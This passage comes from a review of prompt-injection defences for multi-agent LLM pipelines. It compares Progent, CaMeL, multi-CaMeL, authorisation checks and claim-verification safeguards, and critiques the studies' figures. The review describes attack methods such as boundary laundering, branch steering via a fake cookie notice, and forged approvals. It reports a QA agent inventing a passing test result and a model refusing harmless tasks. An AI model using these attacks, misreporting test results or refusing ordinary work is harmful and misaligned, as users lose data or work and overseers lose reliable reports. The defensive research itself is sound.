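Some defences have done well in adaptive tests. Progent is a program that checks each tool call against a list of permitted actions, so the agent cannot make a forbidden call even if an attacker persuades it to try. Its designers tested it adaptively and reported low attack success rates. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds agent-security tools, repeated this kind of test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack designed specifically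 against Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time.

The figures make this evidence look much stronger than it is. The attackers knew how Progent worked, but they used one handmade attack rather than a process that learned from failures. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the changes meant to get past Progent also made the agent less likely to obey the attack, so the low success rate may be due as much to a poor attack as to a good defence. The average also covers three environments, and in one of them no attack succeeded even without a defence. In the other two, the average success rates were about 39% without Progent, 6% with the standard attack against Progent and 4% with the attack adapted to it. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

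Ma and colleagues' results add support, because their attacker did learn from its earlier attempts. The attack success rate against Progent fell from 8.2% to 7.7% on GPT-4o-mini. It rose slightly on three of the other four models, but never above 4.6%. These figures may be a little low, since the attacker practised against a version of Progent that used a different language model to write its rules. On a second, more open-ended set of tasks, Progent again allowed few additional attacks, but GPT-4o-mini's completion rate for ordinary tasks fell from 46.7% to 6.7%. Some of the apparent safety on those tasks may therefore come from an inability to complete them, as with CAMEL in ACIArena.

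CaMeL, which restricts the information that can reach an agent's tools, also held up in these tests. So did ROPE, although some of the researchers who ran the tests also designed it. Defences that limit actions generally did better than those that look for suspicious text. DRIFT was a partial exception, as the success rate of attacks against it more than doubled. It limits actions but also relies on a language model's judgement while the agent works.

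Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, report a larger contrast. They gave a chatbot three secrets and tested nine configurations, including one with no defence. The attacker was another language model, which could read every reply and make ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds. Five defences used alone, such as warnings to the model and screening of the user's messages, failed after 39 to 277 rounds. An output filter, which blocked any reply containing text from the chatbot's private instructions, had no recorded leaks. Deep and colleagues put the number of attacks on the filter at 15,000, but the six runs of 5,000 attacks they describe would total 30,000.

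The test confirms that short trials can mislead. One defence leaked only a small part of its instructions in the first 25 rounds but nearly everything by round 277. The output filter's perfect score is less informative, because the judge looked for much the same text that the filter blocked. A secret revealed in code could have passed the filter and still counted as no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They work partly for a company that sells testing tools, and they conclude that every defence that relied on the model eventually broke. Yet when they combined every defence except the output filter, no secret leaked in 5,000 attacks. The worst result scored 0.10 on their scale, where a single leaked secret would have scored 0.30.

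The attacker in this test was the chatbot's user, not someone who had planted text in a document. An exact filter works best when the owner can list what the system must never reveal. It would not help the library against a false claim about a warehouse closure, since the owner cannot list every false claim in advance.

The study by He and colleagues provides a different kind of counterexample. They trained a model against a varied set of automatically generated attacks and kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%. This suggests that adaptive testing can help improve a defence as well as break it. But they tested their own defence, and the experience with image classifiers is a reason to wait for others to try to break it.

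### Problems of comparison and reach

Adaptive tests make defences harder to compare than a shared suite does, because each defence faces different attacks. A low success rate may mean that the defence is strong, or that the attacker was unskilled or stopped too soon. A successful attack is easier to interpret, because one is enough to show that a defence can fail.

The results are also difficult to reproduce. Kurakin and colleagues write that most researchers withhold their code or attacking models for fear of misuse. They found only one adaptive attacker that was openly available and reproducible. It succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with its usual defences on, while a version of their own succeeded in 6 within 25 queries. In their main test, the strongest attacker succeeded against the same model in 99 of 100 scenarios. The two tests used different attackers,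 goals, budgets and defences, so the numbers do not conflict, but neither is a general attack success rate for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Ma and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They publish the program that revises the attacks, so other groups can test every defence against the same attacker with the same feedback and number of rounds, although the attack text would vary. They also publish a library of finished attacks, which takes less effort to use, but replaying it against a new defence is a static test again. Their results come from single runs without confidence intervals, and they warn against drawing conclusions from small differences. The choice of attacker matters even with equal budgets. Against PIGuard, the best of four earlier adaptive attacks succeeded 18.1% of the time, compared with 28.0% for theirs.

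These studies attack one agent or chatbot at a time, which is the largest gap in the evidence on poisoned chains. An and colleagues' revised attacks on ACI-Sentinel are a rare exception. A second agent might make the attack harder, because the attacker's text would have to survive another handoff. It might also make no difference, because an attacker can revise the text using only the pipeline's final result, without knowing how many agents the pipeline contains.

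An adaptive attacker's success would depend heavily on how often its early attempts work. Ma and colleagues left out AgentDojo's office workspace because agents there completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of cases, which gave their attacker too little to learn from. If nearly every early attempt on a long pipeline failed, an adaptive attacker could face the same difficulty and might need a far larger budget or some way to see partial progress. Dong and colleagues have already rebuilt many of AgentDojo's tasks for a planner and an executor, so researchers could run the same adaptive attacker on the one-agent and two-agent versions and compare success rates at each budget.

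## The case for relying on the pipeline's structure

Even an adaptive test cannot show that no attack will succeed, so some researchers try to build pipelines in which untrusted content cannot determine the agent's actions. If nothing on a web page can add a recipient to an email, neither the attacker's wording nor the number of attempts matters. Progent, which held up in its retest, limits the actions an agent may take. Stricter designs also limit what can influence the agent's choice among those actions.

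Supporters of this approach want to establish safety by reasoning about how the system works. They would measure attack success rates mainly to check that programmers built the system as intended. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%.

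### What a proof can cover

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) formalizes the argument mathematically, with computer-checked proofs. It considers agents that fix a plan before they read any untrusted content. While the plan runs, a monitor that is ordinary software, not a language model, allows or blocks each tool call. One theorem concerns a simple rule: when the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that a planted instruction could call.

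The theorem compares this agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys planted text. The real agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn no more about the user's data from it than from the imaginary one. The rule achieves this whatever text the model obeys, including wordings that nobody has tried. The theorem assumes that each obeyed instruction makes a single tool call, and that the user's secrets and the monitor's responses do not affect when the model obeys.

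The library's pipeline has to send an email after reading the supplier's page, so the rule would stop the librarian's email as well as the attacker's. Dongol notes that even a monitor that blocked every call would be secure by this definition.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is a less drastic design. (It has no connection with CAMEL, the multi-agent system tested in ACIArena.) It builds on a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one language model has tools but sees only trusted instructions, and another reads untrusted content but has no tools. A CaMeL agent works like this:

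1. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as an address in an email, the interpreter gives the text to the reading model, which returns a value. The planning model never sees the text or the value.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. A value worked out from other values inherits their tags.
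5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against security policies. One policy might allow emails only to trusted recipients and ask the user about anyone else.

Suppose a single CaMeL agent did all the library's work. Its program would fetch the supplier's page, have the reading model summarise it, and then email the summary to the head librarian. A planted request could spoil the summary, but the planning model would have chosen the only recipient before the agent fetched the page.

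The tags matter when the program takes something important from untrusted text. If a user asks the agent to send a document to Bob at the address in the meeting notes, anyone who can edit the notes can change the address without changing the plan. The 2023 pattern did not protect against this. CaMeL can stop the email because the address is tagged as coming from the notes.

The fixed program provides control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as having this property if its tool calls stay within a plan determined only by the user's instruction and other trusted information. The plan may branch, and untrusted data may affect which branch the agent takes but cannot add a new one.

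### Secure agents in an insecure pipeline

Peters-Gill and colleagues asked whether a pipeline has control-flow integrity if each of its agents has it. They studied hierarchies in which a parent agent calls child agents as tools, and each child treats its parent as its user.

A parent agent can write untrusted data into a child agent's instructions without breaking its own rules, because its own planning model never sees the data. The child also follows its rules when its planning model reads whatever its user, in this case the parent, sends. But an instruction planted in the data can then change the child's plan. The researchers call this failure "boundary laundering" because the data becomes trusted simply by crossing from one agent to another.

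A demonstration of this weakness used three CaMeL agents running GPT-5.2: an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and the database contained a planted instruction. The attack did not change the orchestrator's or the database agent's program, but it added a step to the notification agent's program that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The library's pipeline would have the same weakness if the sender received the summariser's note as part of its instructions.

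Protecting each agent separately still blocks some attacks. In one published attack, planted text has to make a database agent open a private database. The attack failed in all five trials against CaMeL agents because the database agent had already fixed its plan.

The researchers also prove that the weakness is general. Take any hierarchy of two or more agents in which at least one tool returns untrusted data. The system as a whole lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent has it. The proof rests on two assumptions about what users can ask for:

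- For any tool an agent has, some request makes the agent call it and return the result.
- For any two tools, including other agents, some request makes the agent call one and then call the other with an argument that depends on the first result.

Both assumptions describe ordinary delegation, so they are easy to accept. Together they guarantee that some request will put a tool's output into an agent's instructions. The result does not show how often users make such requests, or how often a model would obey the planted text. A pipeline that performs only one fixed job might never be exposed.

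### A separate channel for data

The repair, called multi-CaMeL, splits each call to a child agent into a plain-language message and a set of named values. The child's planning model reads the message but cannot read the values, which the child's program can fetch when it runs. In the library example, an orchestrator would tell the sender to email the attached note to the head librarian, and would pass the note itself as a value.

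The interpreter enforces the split by rejecting any call whose message depends on a tool's output, so each child agent's plan depends only on trusted text. Replacing every call to a child with that child's plan gives one large plan for the system, and untrusted data cannot add anything to it. The interpreter also keeps each value's tags attached as the value moves between agents, so security policies can apply across the whole system.

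This argument covers only hierarchies in which each agent has a single parent. It does not extend to agents that exchange messages as equals or communicate through shared memory, as Wang's did. It also assumes that the interpreter tracks every value that depends on a tool's output, which CaMeL's interpreter does not do. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, point out that a program can reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. CaMeL tags the variable if a step that depends on the secret changes it. If the program skips that step, the variable stays untagged, even though its unchanged value reveals just as much. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL has the same gap, so their argument supports the design more firmly than the existing software.

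### A score of 0.2% for a design with a known hole

To measure the difference, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo, which divides AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialist agents under an orchestrator. They ran its 949 attacked cases on five models with security policies turned off, so the results reflect only the fixed plans and the separate data channel. The table gives the attack success rates.

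| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The 0.2% amounts to nine successful attacks in 4,745 runs, all of them cases of boundary laundering. On three of the five models, none of the suite's attacks succeeded, even though the same researchers had already broken this design on purpose. The nine successes came from a weakness that an informed attacker could target, but someone who saw only the average, a 98% reduction in successful attacks, might put them down to bad luck. The suite probably missed the weakness so often because its attacks come from AgentDojo, whose designers wrote them for single agents.

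The zeros in the last column need the same caution. GPT-5.5 also scored 0.0% without CaMeL, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might well succeed against it. Even for attacks of this kind, with no successes in 949 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends up to 0.4%. The suite therefore cannot distinguish multi-CaMeL from an undefended GPT-5.5, and the reason to trust multi-CaMeL more is the argument about its structure.

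### The cost in completed tasks

The next table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack. AssetOpsBench is a set of multi-agent tasks about managing industrial equipment, and the figures cover the 112 tasks that were possible with the available data. Fable 5 refused many harmless MultiAgentDojo tasks, so its figures there leave out 52 of the 97 tasks.

| Model | MultiAgentDojo: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | AssetOpsBench: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
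|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the extra loss in task completion from multi-CaMeL, compared with individual CaMeL, as generally modest, which is fair for the two strongest models. On MultiAgentDojo, however, task completion fell by a further 13 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, leaving GPT-4.1 with less than a third of the tasks it had completed without CaMeL. The protection therefore reduced task completion most for the two models that were by far the easiest to attack when undefended. Flash Lite's perfect security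 score means little because it completed only 7.2% of the ordinary tasks.

Most of the failures came from committing to a plan too early. An ordinary agent can add a step when a tool's output calls for one, but a CaMeL agent can only follow branches it wrote in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks that all require such replanning. Each task also includes a helpful instruction in outside content, such as a request to log in before paying. CaMeL completed none of the tasks on any of the four models in the main results, while GPT-4o with no defence completed 53%. No attack succeeded against CaMeL.

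Li and colleagues designed their suite around what CaMeL forbids, so the zero result represents one extreme. They also found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need replanning, which puts AgentDojo near the other extreme. A company would have to know how much of its own work needs replanning before it could use either figure.

A fixed plan can also carry forward an error that no attacker caused. In several AssetOpsBench runs, a child agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar. The parent's program used the wrong data because its planning model had finished before the answer came back.

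### Containing an agent that has already failed

CaMeL tries to stop planted text from reaching the model that plans. Another structural approach is to assume that some agent will be compromised anyway and to check its decisions before they take effect. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested this on a pipeline of four agents. A supervisor passes on the task, a researcher gathers information, a validator approves or rejects the proposed action, and an executor carries it out on a database of emails. They ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, with each of three random seeds.

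In the main attack, a program replaced the validator and forged an approval every time. Every unsafe action went ahead when there was no further protection, but none did when an authorisation check was placed in front of the executor. The researchers compromised the validator themselves in every trial under both conditions, so the 100% compromise rate doesn't measure how easily a real attacker could do it.

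The authorisation check has two parts. The executor requires a signed token, valid once and for one task, which can show who approved the action. It separately checks whether a policy permits the action, regardless of who approved it. Safin and colleagues tested each part alone against an attacker who had the signing key. Only the policy stopped any attacks, and it stopped all of them.

The drop to 0% is also stronger evidence that the pipeline enforced its policy than that the policy can identify unsafe actions. The researchers copied the main policy from the labels they used to score the tasks, so it could hardly let an unsafe action through. They then wrote a general list of permitted actions without using the labels and got 0% again. This is better evidence that a policy can identify unsafe actions, although the same group wrote both policies and the tasks, and the second policy happened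 to agree with the labels on all 60 tasks. The study shows that a correct policy can contain a compromised agent, but it doesn't show how hard it is to write such a policy for a larger system.

A second attack planted a fabricated approval in a document that the researcher agent retrieved. No unsafe action went ahead, even without the authorisation check. But the validator treated the claim as suspicious and rejected 59.3% of the safe tasks without the check and 49.1% with it. The check can only block actions that the validator has already approved, so it cannot explain the improvement. The two confidence intervals also overlap. Either rejection rate is high enough for an attacker to disrupt the pipeline.

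An additional model call that removed claims of prior approval cut the false rejections to 7.4%. With that call in place, the validator approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, and the authorisation check blocked all of those.

### Structural controls combined with detectors

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* tests 14 kinds of attack, with 50 versions of each, on six agents that analyse financial documents. With only written instructions to resist, 31.2% of attacks succeeded. Four defences together reduced this to 4.2%:

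- Signed messages carry a record of which agents contributed to them, and agents quarantine any message without a valid signature.
- Sanitisers between agents check the format and length of each message and use a classifier to look for instructions.
- Access rules limit each agent to the tools its role requires.
- A monitor flags unusual patterns of communication.

The table gives the success rate for each group of attacks. The average weights the 14 kinds of attack equally.

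| Defence | User input (3 kinds) | Tool output (4) | Messages between agents (4) | Orchestrator's coordination (3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Sanitisers | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Access rules | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Monitor | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
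| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

The average for all four defences comes to 3.2%, not the published 4.2%, although the same calculation reproduces the 31.2% exactly. Either figure is a large improvement but not a structural guarantee. The sanitisers were the most effective single defence, but they depend partly on recognising an attack. The access rules don't depend on this, but they helped least on average, though they stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. The researchers refined their attacks against the written instructions but not against the four defences, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

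The drop from 31% to 2.8% with signed messages is surprisingly large, because an agent that has obeyed a planted instruction can still put a valid signature on its corrupted output, much as the attacker with the stolen key could in the study by Safin and colleagues. The result may therefore depend on how the tests inserted the malicious messages. Signing should work well against forged messages but much less well against a genuine agent that has been misled.

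### False data within a permitted plan

Control-flow integrity gives little protection against false statements. If the library's plan has a branch for urgent emails, the false warehouse closure can trigger that branch. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues call this "branch steering" in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where a plan needs many branches because the planning model cannot know what will appear. In one of their attacks, an advertisement looked like a cookie notice. The plan already had a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

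In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) built a suite around this weakness. Of 74 attacks, 67 succeeded against an ordinary agent and 65 (87.8%) against the adapted CaMeL, so fixing the plan in advance made almost no difference. This is compatible with the 0.2% on MultiAgentDojo because the two suites test for different failures. The adapted version also leaves out CaMeL's security policies, which are meant to control how data can be used within a plan.

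Zingrillo and colleagues then added limits to each branch. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the planning model lists the sites that each branch may contact and the values it may send, and separate software checks every outgoing request. No attack in their suite succeeded against this version, which kept 97% of its benign utility. As with ACI-Sentinel, the same group designed the suite and the defence. The limits also do not test whether the statement that selected a branch is true, so they would not detect the false closure.

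### Who writes the policies

Someone has to decide which recipients, sites and values are acceptable. Willison quotes CaMeL's designers admitting that users must specify and maintain the security policies. If the system asks for approval too often, tired users may start agreeing to everything.

Requiring approval can also fail if the approval is too broad. Dongol describes an agent that needs permission before each email. If the user's approval allows any one email, a planted instruction can make the agent send private data first, and the user's own reply never goes out. Approving the exact text and recipient prevents this, but then the user has to read every message.

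Policies can also make an agent less useful. According to Garby and colleagues, switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves its utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without policies, so a multi-CaMeL system that also controlled its data would probably complete fewer tasks than they report. Zingrillo and colleagues have a language model write the limits for each branch. This saves the user work, but the protection then depends on how accurately the model infers what the user wanted to allow.

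### What the guarantees leave out

A proof covers only the attacker and the system it describes. Dongol analyses 25 small example agents, one of which uses a planning model, a reading model and tags like CaMeL's. This agent is secure whatever the reading model does, as long as the attacker sees only the messages the agent sends. If the attacker can also see refused requests, perhaps in an error message, private data can leak through them. Security also has a drawback in this example, because the monitor refuses the honest reply too.

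In another example, the plan sends one of two harmless messages depending on the reading model's answer. Both messages pass the tag check, but a planted instruction can make the answer depend on the user's private notes, so the attacker learns something about the notes from which message arrives. CaMeL has a stricter mode intended to prevent this, which Dongol leaves for future work.

Garby and colleagues found a leak outside CaMeL's interpreter. CaMeL retries a program that fails, and a secret can determine whether a policy makes the program fail. Each failure reveals one bit, but repeated retries could reveal the whole secret. Multi-CaMeL avoids this leak because it does not retry.

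A designer also can't assume that two safe arrangements stay safe when combined. One of Dongol's agents is secure if it can only read an inbox or only fetch web pages, but leaks information if it can do both. Boundary laundering is a similar failure between agents, but Dongol's framework excludes multi-agent systems. It also excludes attacks that misuse an agent without revealing information.

Garby and colleagues designed a programming language for agents that tracks where information comes from. Their theorem is broader because it proves the tracking sound for every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. Their agent completed about as many AgentDojo banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off. Attacks on Garby's agent still succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

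## Does a pipeline spread the poison or filter it?

Each extra step gives an attack another agent to mislead but also another chance to fail, as when the library's summariser leaves the planted request out of its note. Some researchers find that later steps mostly adopt whatever they receive, while others find that later steps can repair it. They also disagree about whether the outcome depends more on the language model or on the arrangement of the agents, which affects whether a pipeline's owner should buy a better model or redesign the system.

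### Evidence that errors spread

Xie and colleagues built teams of three or four agents in six frameworks, which are software kits for connecting agents. Two teams worked in a chain, two in a star around a manager, and two in a mesh where every agent read everything. They planted one false claim, an outdated notice about where the team's data was stored, and counted the agents that adopted it. Every agent adopted it in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89% did in the sixth, LangChain. Adding a reviewer did not reliably stop the claim.

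These figures are high partly because the claim was in the first agent's standing instructions, which an agent is supposed to follow. Xie and colleagues put it there to start every run with the same error, and do not present it as an attack. In a separate test, an attacker inserted a false claim into an ordinary message. When the claim was stated plainly, it corrupted the final result in at most about 12% of runs, except in one framework's mathematics tasks, where the rate was 47%. When the attacker made the claim look like a credible part of the work, the rate rose to between 77% and 100% in five of the frameworks, and was 32% to 52% in CrewAI. Most of these pipelines therefore filtered out the false claim unless it was disguised.

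Where the claim started also mattered. In the two star-shaped teams, every agent adopted a claim that began with the manager. When it began with a worker, only 16% of agents adopted it in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph. The manager's filtering cannot explain the whole difference, because the share in a team of four would have been 25% if only that first worker had held the claim, so the worker itself must often have ignored it.

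Xie and colleagues also describe the spread mathematically. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t, β the chance that an agent holding it passes it to a reader, and δ the chance that an agent drops it. Then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) [1 − ∏ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

where the product runs over the agents whose output i reads. The last bracket has the same form as the model by Sharma and colleagues, and the new element is recovery. While few agents hold the claim, the formula predicts growth if

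βρ > δ

where ρ, the spectral radius, measures how strongly the agents feed back into one another. It is 4 for a mesh of five agents and 2 for a star of five. In a straight chain nothing feeds back, so ρ is 0 and the claim should die out. Yet when the researchers tracked a meaningless codeword through a five-agent chain, it reached 92% of the agents. The condition describes growth over many rounds, and a short chain finishes before that matters. Xie and colleagues call it a heuristic, and it gives no useful warning for a straight pipeline like the library's.

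### What their safeguard changed

Xie and colleagues propose a safeguard that splits each message into separate claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. It sends contradicted claims back for rewriting. In its fastest mode, it labels uncertain claims and passes them on, but keeps them out of the record.

This mode kept the false claim out of the final result in 89% of runs, compared with 32% for the baseline. The baseline has some defense, since each agent reviews its own message before sending it. Both averages include the plainly stated claims, most of which failed even without the safeguard. In the published results, self-review stopped 6% of the disguised claims and the safeguard stopped 86%, so the averages understate the improvement. The safeguard was weaker in LangGraph, where it stopped only 58% of one type of disguised claim. It also processed about two thirds more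 text than self-review for each usable result.

Two rival defences kept the false claim out in 79% and 76% of runs, but they produced a usable, uncorrupted result in only 11% and 16%, because they mostly stopped the work. When the safeguard could identify false claims but not block them, it protected 3% of runs, compared with 2% with no safeguard.

### Evidence that later steps repair

A reviewer who can only comment is much like a detector that cannot block. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a later agent can change the result.

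Their pipeline is a straight chain of a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a quality-assurance (QA) agent. It works on 164 short Python problems. In the attacked runs, the researchers told the engineer, in its role description, to insert subtle bugs. In the basic version, the QA agent writes a report but no agent acts on it, so the engineer's code is final. In the other version, the QA agent either approves the code or lists its faults, and a "fixer" rewrites the code using that list. Every agent in a run uses the same model, so the fixer is no more capable than the engineer.

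The table gives the share of problems solved by two families of open models. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | No attack, no fixer | Attack, no fixer | Attack, with fixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 61.6% | 59.1% | 61.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 84.1% | 81.7% | 84.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.5% | 70.7% | 92.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 97.6% | 43.9% | 97.0% |
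| Gemma 3 4B | 62.8% | 54.9% | 59.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.1% | 56.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.1% | 60.4% | 81.1% |

Without the fixer, the largest Qwen model lost 53.7 percentage points to sabotage and the 4B model lost only 2.4. The 4B model solved 84% of the problems when nobody interfered, so low ability does not explain its small loss. It seems to have been worse at following the instruction to write bad code. The trend is less regular for Gemma, whose 12B model lost slightly more than the 27B one. The wording of the roles also mattered. The largest Qwen model lost 39.0 points with the original role descriptions from MetaGPT, the framework the pipeline is based on.

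For the four models of 9B parameters or more, adding the fixer cut the number of solutions spoiled by the attack from 212 to 19. In 7 of those 19 cases, the QA agent approved faulty code after reasoning about it without running it. In one of the 7, it invented a passing result for an input on which the code failed. In 11 cases, the QA agent reported a problem but the fixer's version still failed. The last case was a software error. The QA agent had found the bug, but its report happened to contain the phrase that the program treated as approval. That case accounts for the entire remaining 0.6-point loss for the largest Qwen model.

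McAllister and colleagues conclude that, at every model size, the ability to repair sabotage matched or exceeded the ability to commit it. Their results support this for Qwen, but less well for Gemma. They find no statistically significant loss once the fixer is present, but with Gemma 12B the attack still spoiled 11 solutions and improved only 3. A test on 164 problems could easily miss a real loss of that size.

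The fixer could also compare the code with an uncorrupted description of what it should do, because each agent in this chain sees the original problem and everything that earlier agents wrote. Many later agents lack this advantage. The library's sender, for example, sees only the summariser's note. The same difference may explain why Xie and colleagues got the opposite result, since a bug contradicts the problem statement but nothing in an ordinary task contradicts a plausible notice about where the data is stored.

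Xie and colleagues argue that errors become harder to correct as later work builds on them. Their evidence is that moving the correction from the second step to the sixth raised the number of corrupted rounds from 1.0 to 3.9. That number would rise even if late corrections always worked, because it includes the rounds before the correction. In the study by McAllister and colleagues, the correction came last and usually succeeded. But their attacker corrupted only the engineer and did not try to deceive the fixer. A corrupted architect could have spoiled the plans that the fixer used to check the code.

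### A case for structure that varied only the model

*Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* concludes that an attack's success depends on the pipeline's architecture and that changing the model gives only marginal protection. It tests a pipeline of ten agents, including a reviewer, a critic and a validator, with GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. Once an attack had succeeded, the pipeline recovered the correct answer at most 22% of the time.

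Each of its four attacks has its own definition of success.

| Attack | What counts as success | Success rate across models |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved text | The content passes at least two handoffs without an agent flagging it | 61–72% |
| False result from one agent | The orchestrator commits to it without checking | 79–83% |
| Hijacked plan | The measured compliance with the plan falls below 0.5 | 81–86% |
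| Impostor in place of an agent | Later agents accept and forward its output | 76–78% |

These rates cannot be used to rank the attacks, because passing two handoffs and abandoning half of a plan are different events, and either could be the easier standard to meet. Agents also abandoned their plans in 56 of the paper's 147 recorded runs without an attacker, so some of the "hijacked" plans might have failed anyway. The paper calls the attack through retrieved text the most effective, although it has the lowest success rates. "Most effective" may refer to the fall in correct answers, which was largest under that attack.

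The argument for structure is that the largest difference between models is 7 percentage points, the difference between attacks is 25, and the larger gap is the effect of structure. But the published range for the first attack is 61% to 72%, a difference of 11 points, not 7. More importantly, every run used the same pipeline, so there is no second structure to compare it with. The 25-point gap reflects different attacks and different definitions of success. The number of runs is also unclear. Twenty tasks, three versions of each attack, four attacks and three models would make 720 runs, not the 1,080 reported, which would require thirty tasks.

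The paper supports its conclusion with a formula in which an attack's probability of success is the chance that a message between agents breaks a security rule. It argues that changing the model should make no difference because the formula has no term for the model. But the models write most of the messages, and a model that leaves a planted instruction out of its summary changes the chance that the next message breaks a rule.

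Wang's marker study found this kind of difference between models. Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. It never carried out an attack in Wang's undefended text tests, but every attack on the ten-agent pipeline succeeded more than 60% of the time with every model, including Sonnet. The model was the same, so the gap must come from the attacks, the pipelines or the scoring.

Scoring alone could account for much of it. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a study of attacks that persist in an agent's memory, o4-mini saved the poisoned text in all 40 runs and never acted on it. GPT-4o also saved it every time and acted on it in 12.5% of runs. A test that counts forwarding or storing would give a 100% attack success rate for both models, while one that counts the final action would give 0% and 12.5%. Results for the same model also differ between studies. GPT-4o-mini saved the text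 in 97.5% of runs and never acted on it, but it carried out every stored-memory attack in Wang's study.

### Changing the structure and keeping the model

In *Agent-Fence*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues reversed the design of the ten-agent study by running one model, Qwen2.5-32B, in eight frameworks. They tried 14 kinds of attack while the agents answered research questions. They counted a "break" when the record showed that an agent had exceeded its authority, adopted a corrupted goal or given a wrong answer because of the attack. The average break rate ranged from 0.29 in LangGraph to 0.51 in AutoGPT. Since the model was the same throughout, the difference must have come from the frameworks.

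The averages do not show which feature made the difference, because each framework kept its own tools, memory and retry rules. The eight averages also cover slightly different attacks, since the researchers left out those that a framework could not receive. Changing one feature at a time was more informative. When the researchers stopped two of the agents from saving to long-term memory, breaks caused by poisoned search material and manipulated plans fell by up to 35%. Safin and colleagues took the same approach with their authorisation check.

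A framework's name doesn't reliably predict its safety. CrewAI had a higher break rate than LangGraph (0.48 against 0.29), but in Xie and colleagues' tests, disguised claims corrupted 32% to 52% of CrewAI's results and 98% to 100% of LangGraph's. The studies used different tasks, framework setups and definitions of success. An and colleagues found with CORBA that even the wording of a role can make this much difference.

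The closest thing to a direct comparison is *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025), which combined three models, five arrangements of agents and three frameworks, and ran the same kind of attack on every combination. Averaging its published results over the other factors gives these attack success rates:

| What varied | Lowest average | Highest average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 50% (GPT-4o) | 66% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 16 points |
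| Arrangement | 51% (mesh) | 64% (star) | 13 points |
| Framework | 55% (OWL) | 60% (LangManus) | 5 points |

The choice of model made the most difference, followed closely by the arrangement of the pipeline. The choice of framework made little difference, probably because the researchers imposed the same five arrangements on each one, whereas Puppala and colleagues let each framework keep its own design. This ranking applies only to the three models tested, all now old. A wider range of models could have increased the difference between models, and adding a pipeline with a strict permission check could have increased the difference between arrangements.

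### The model provider's filter

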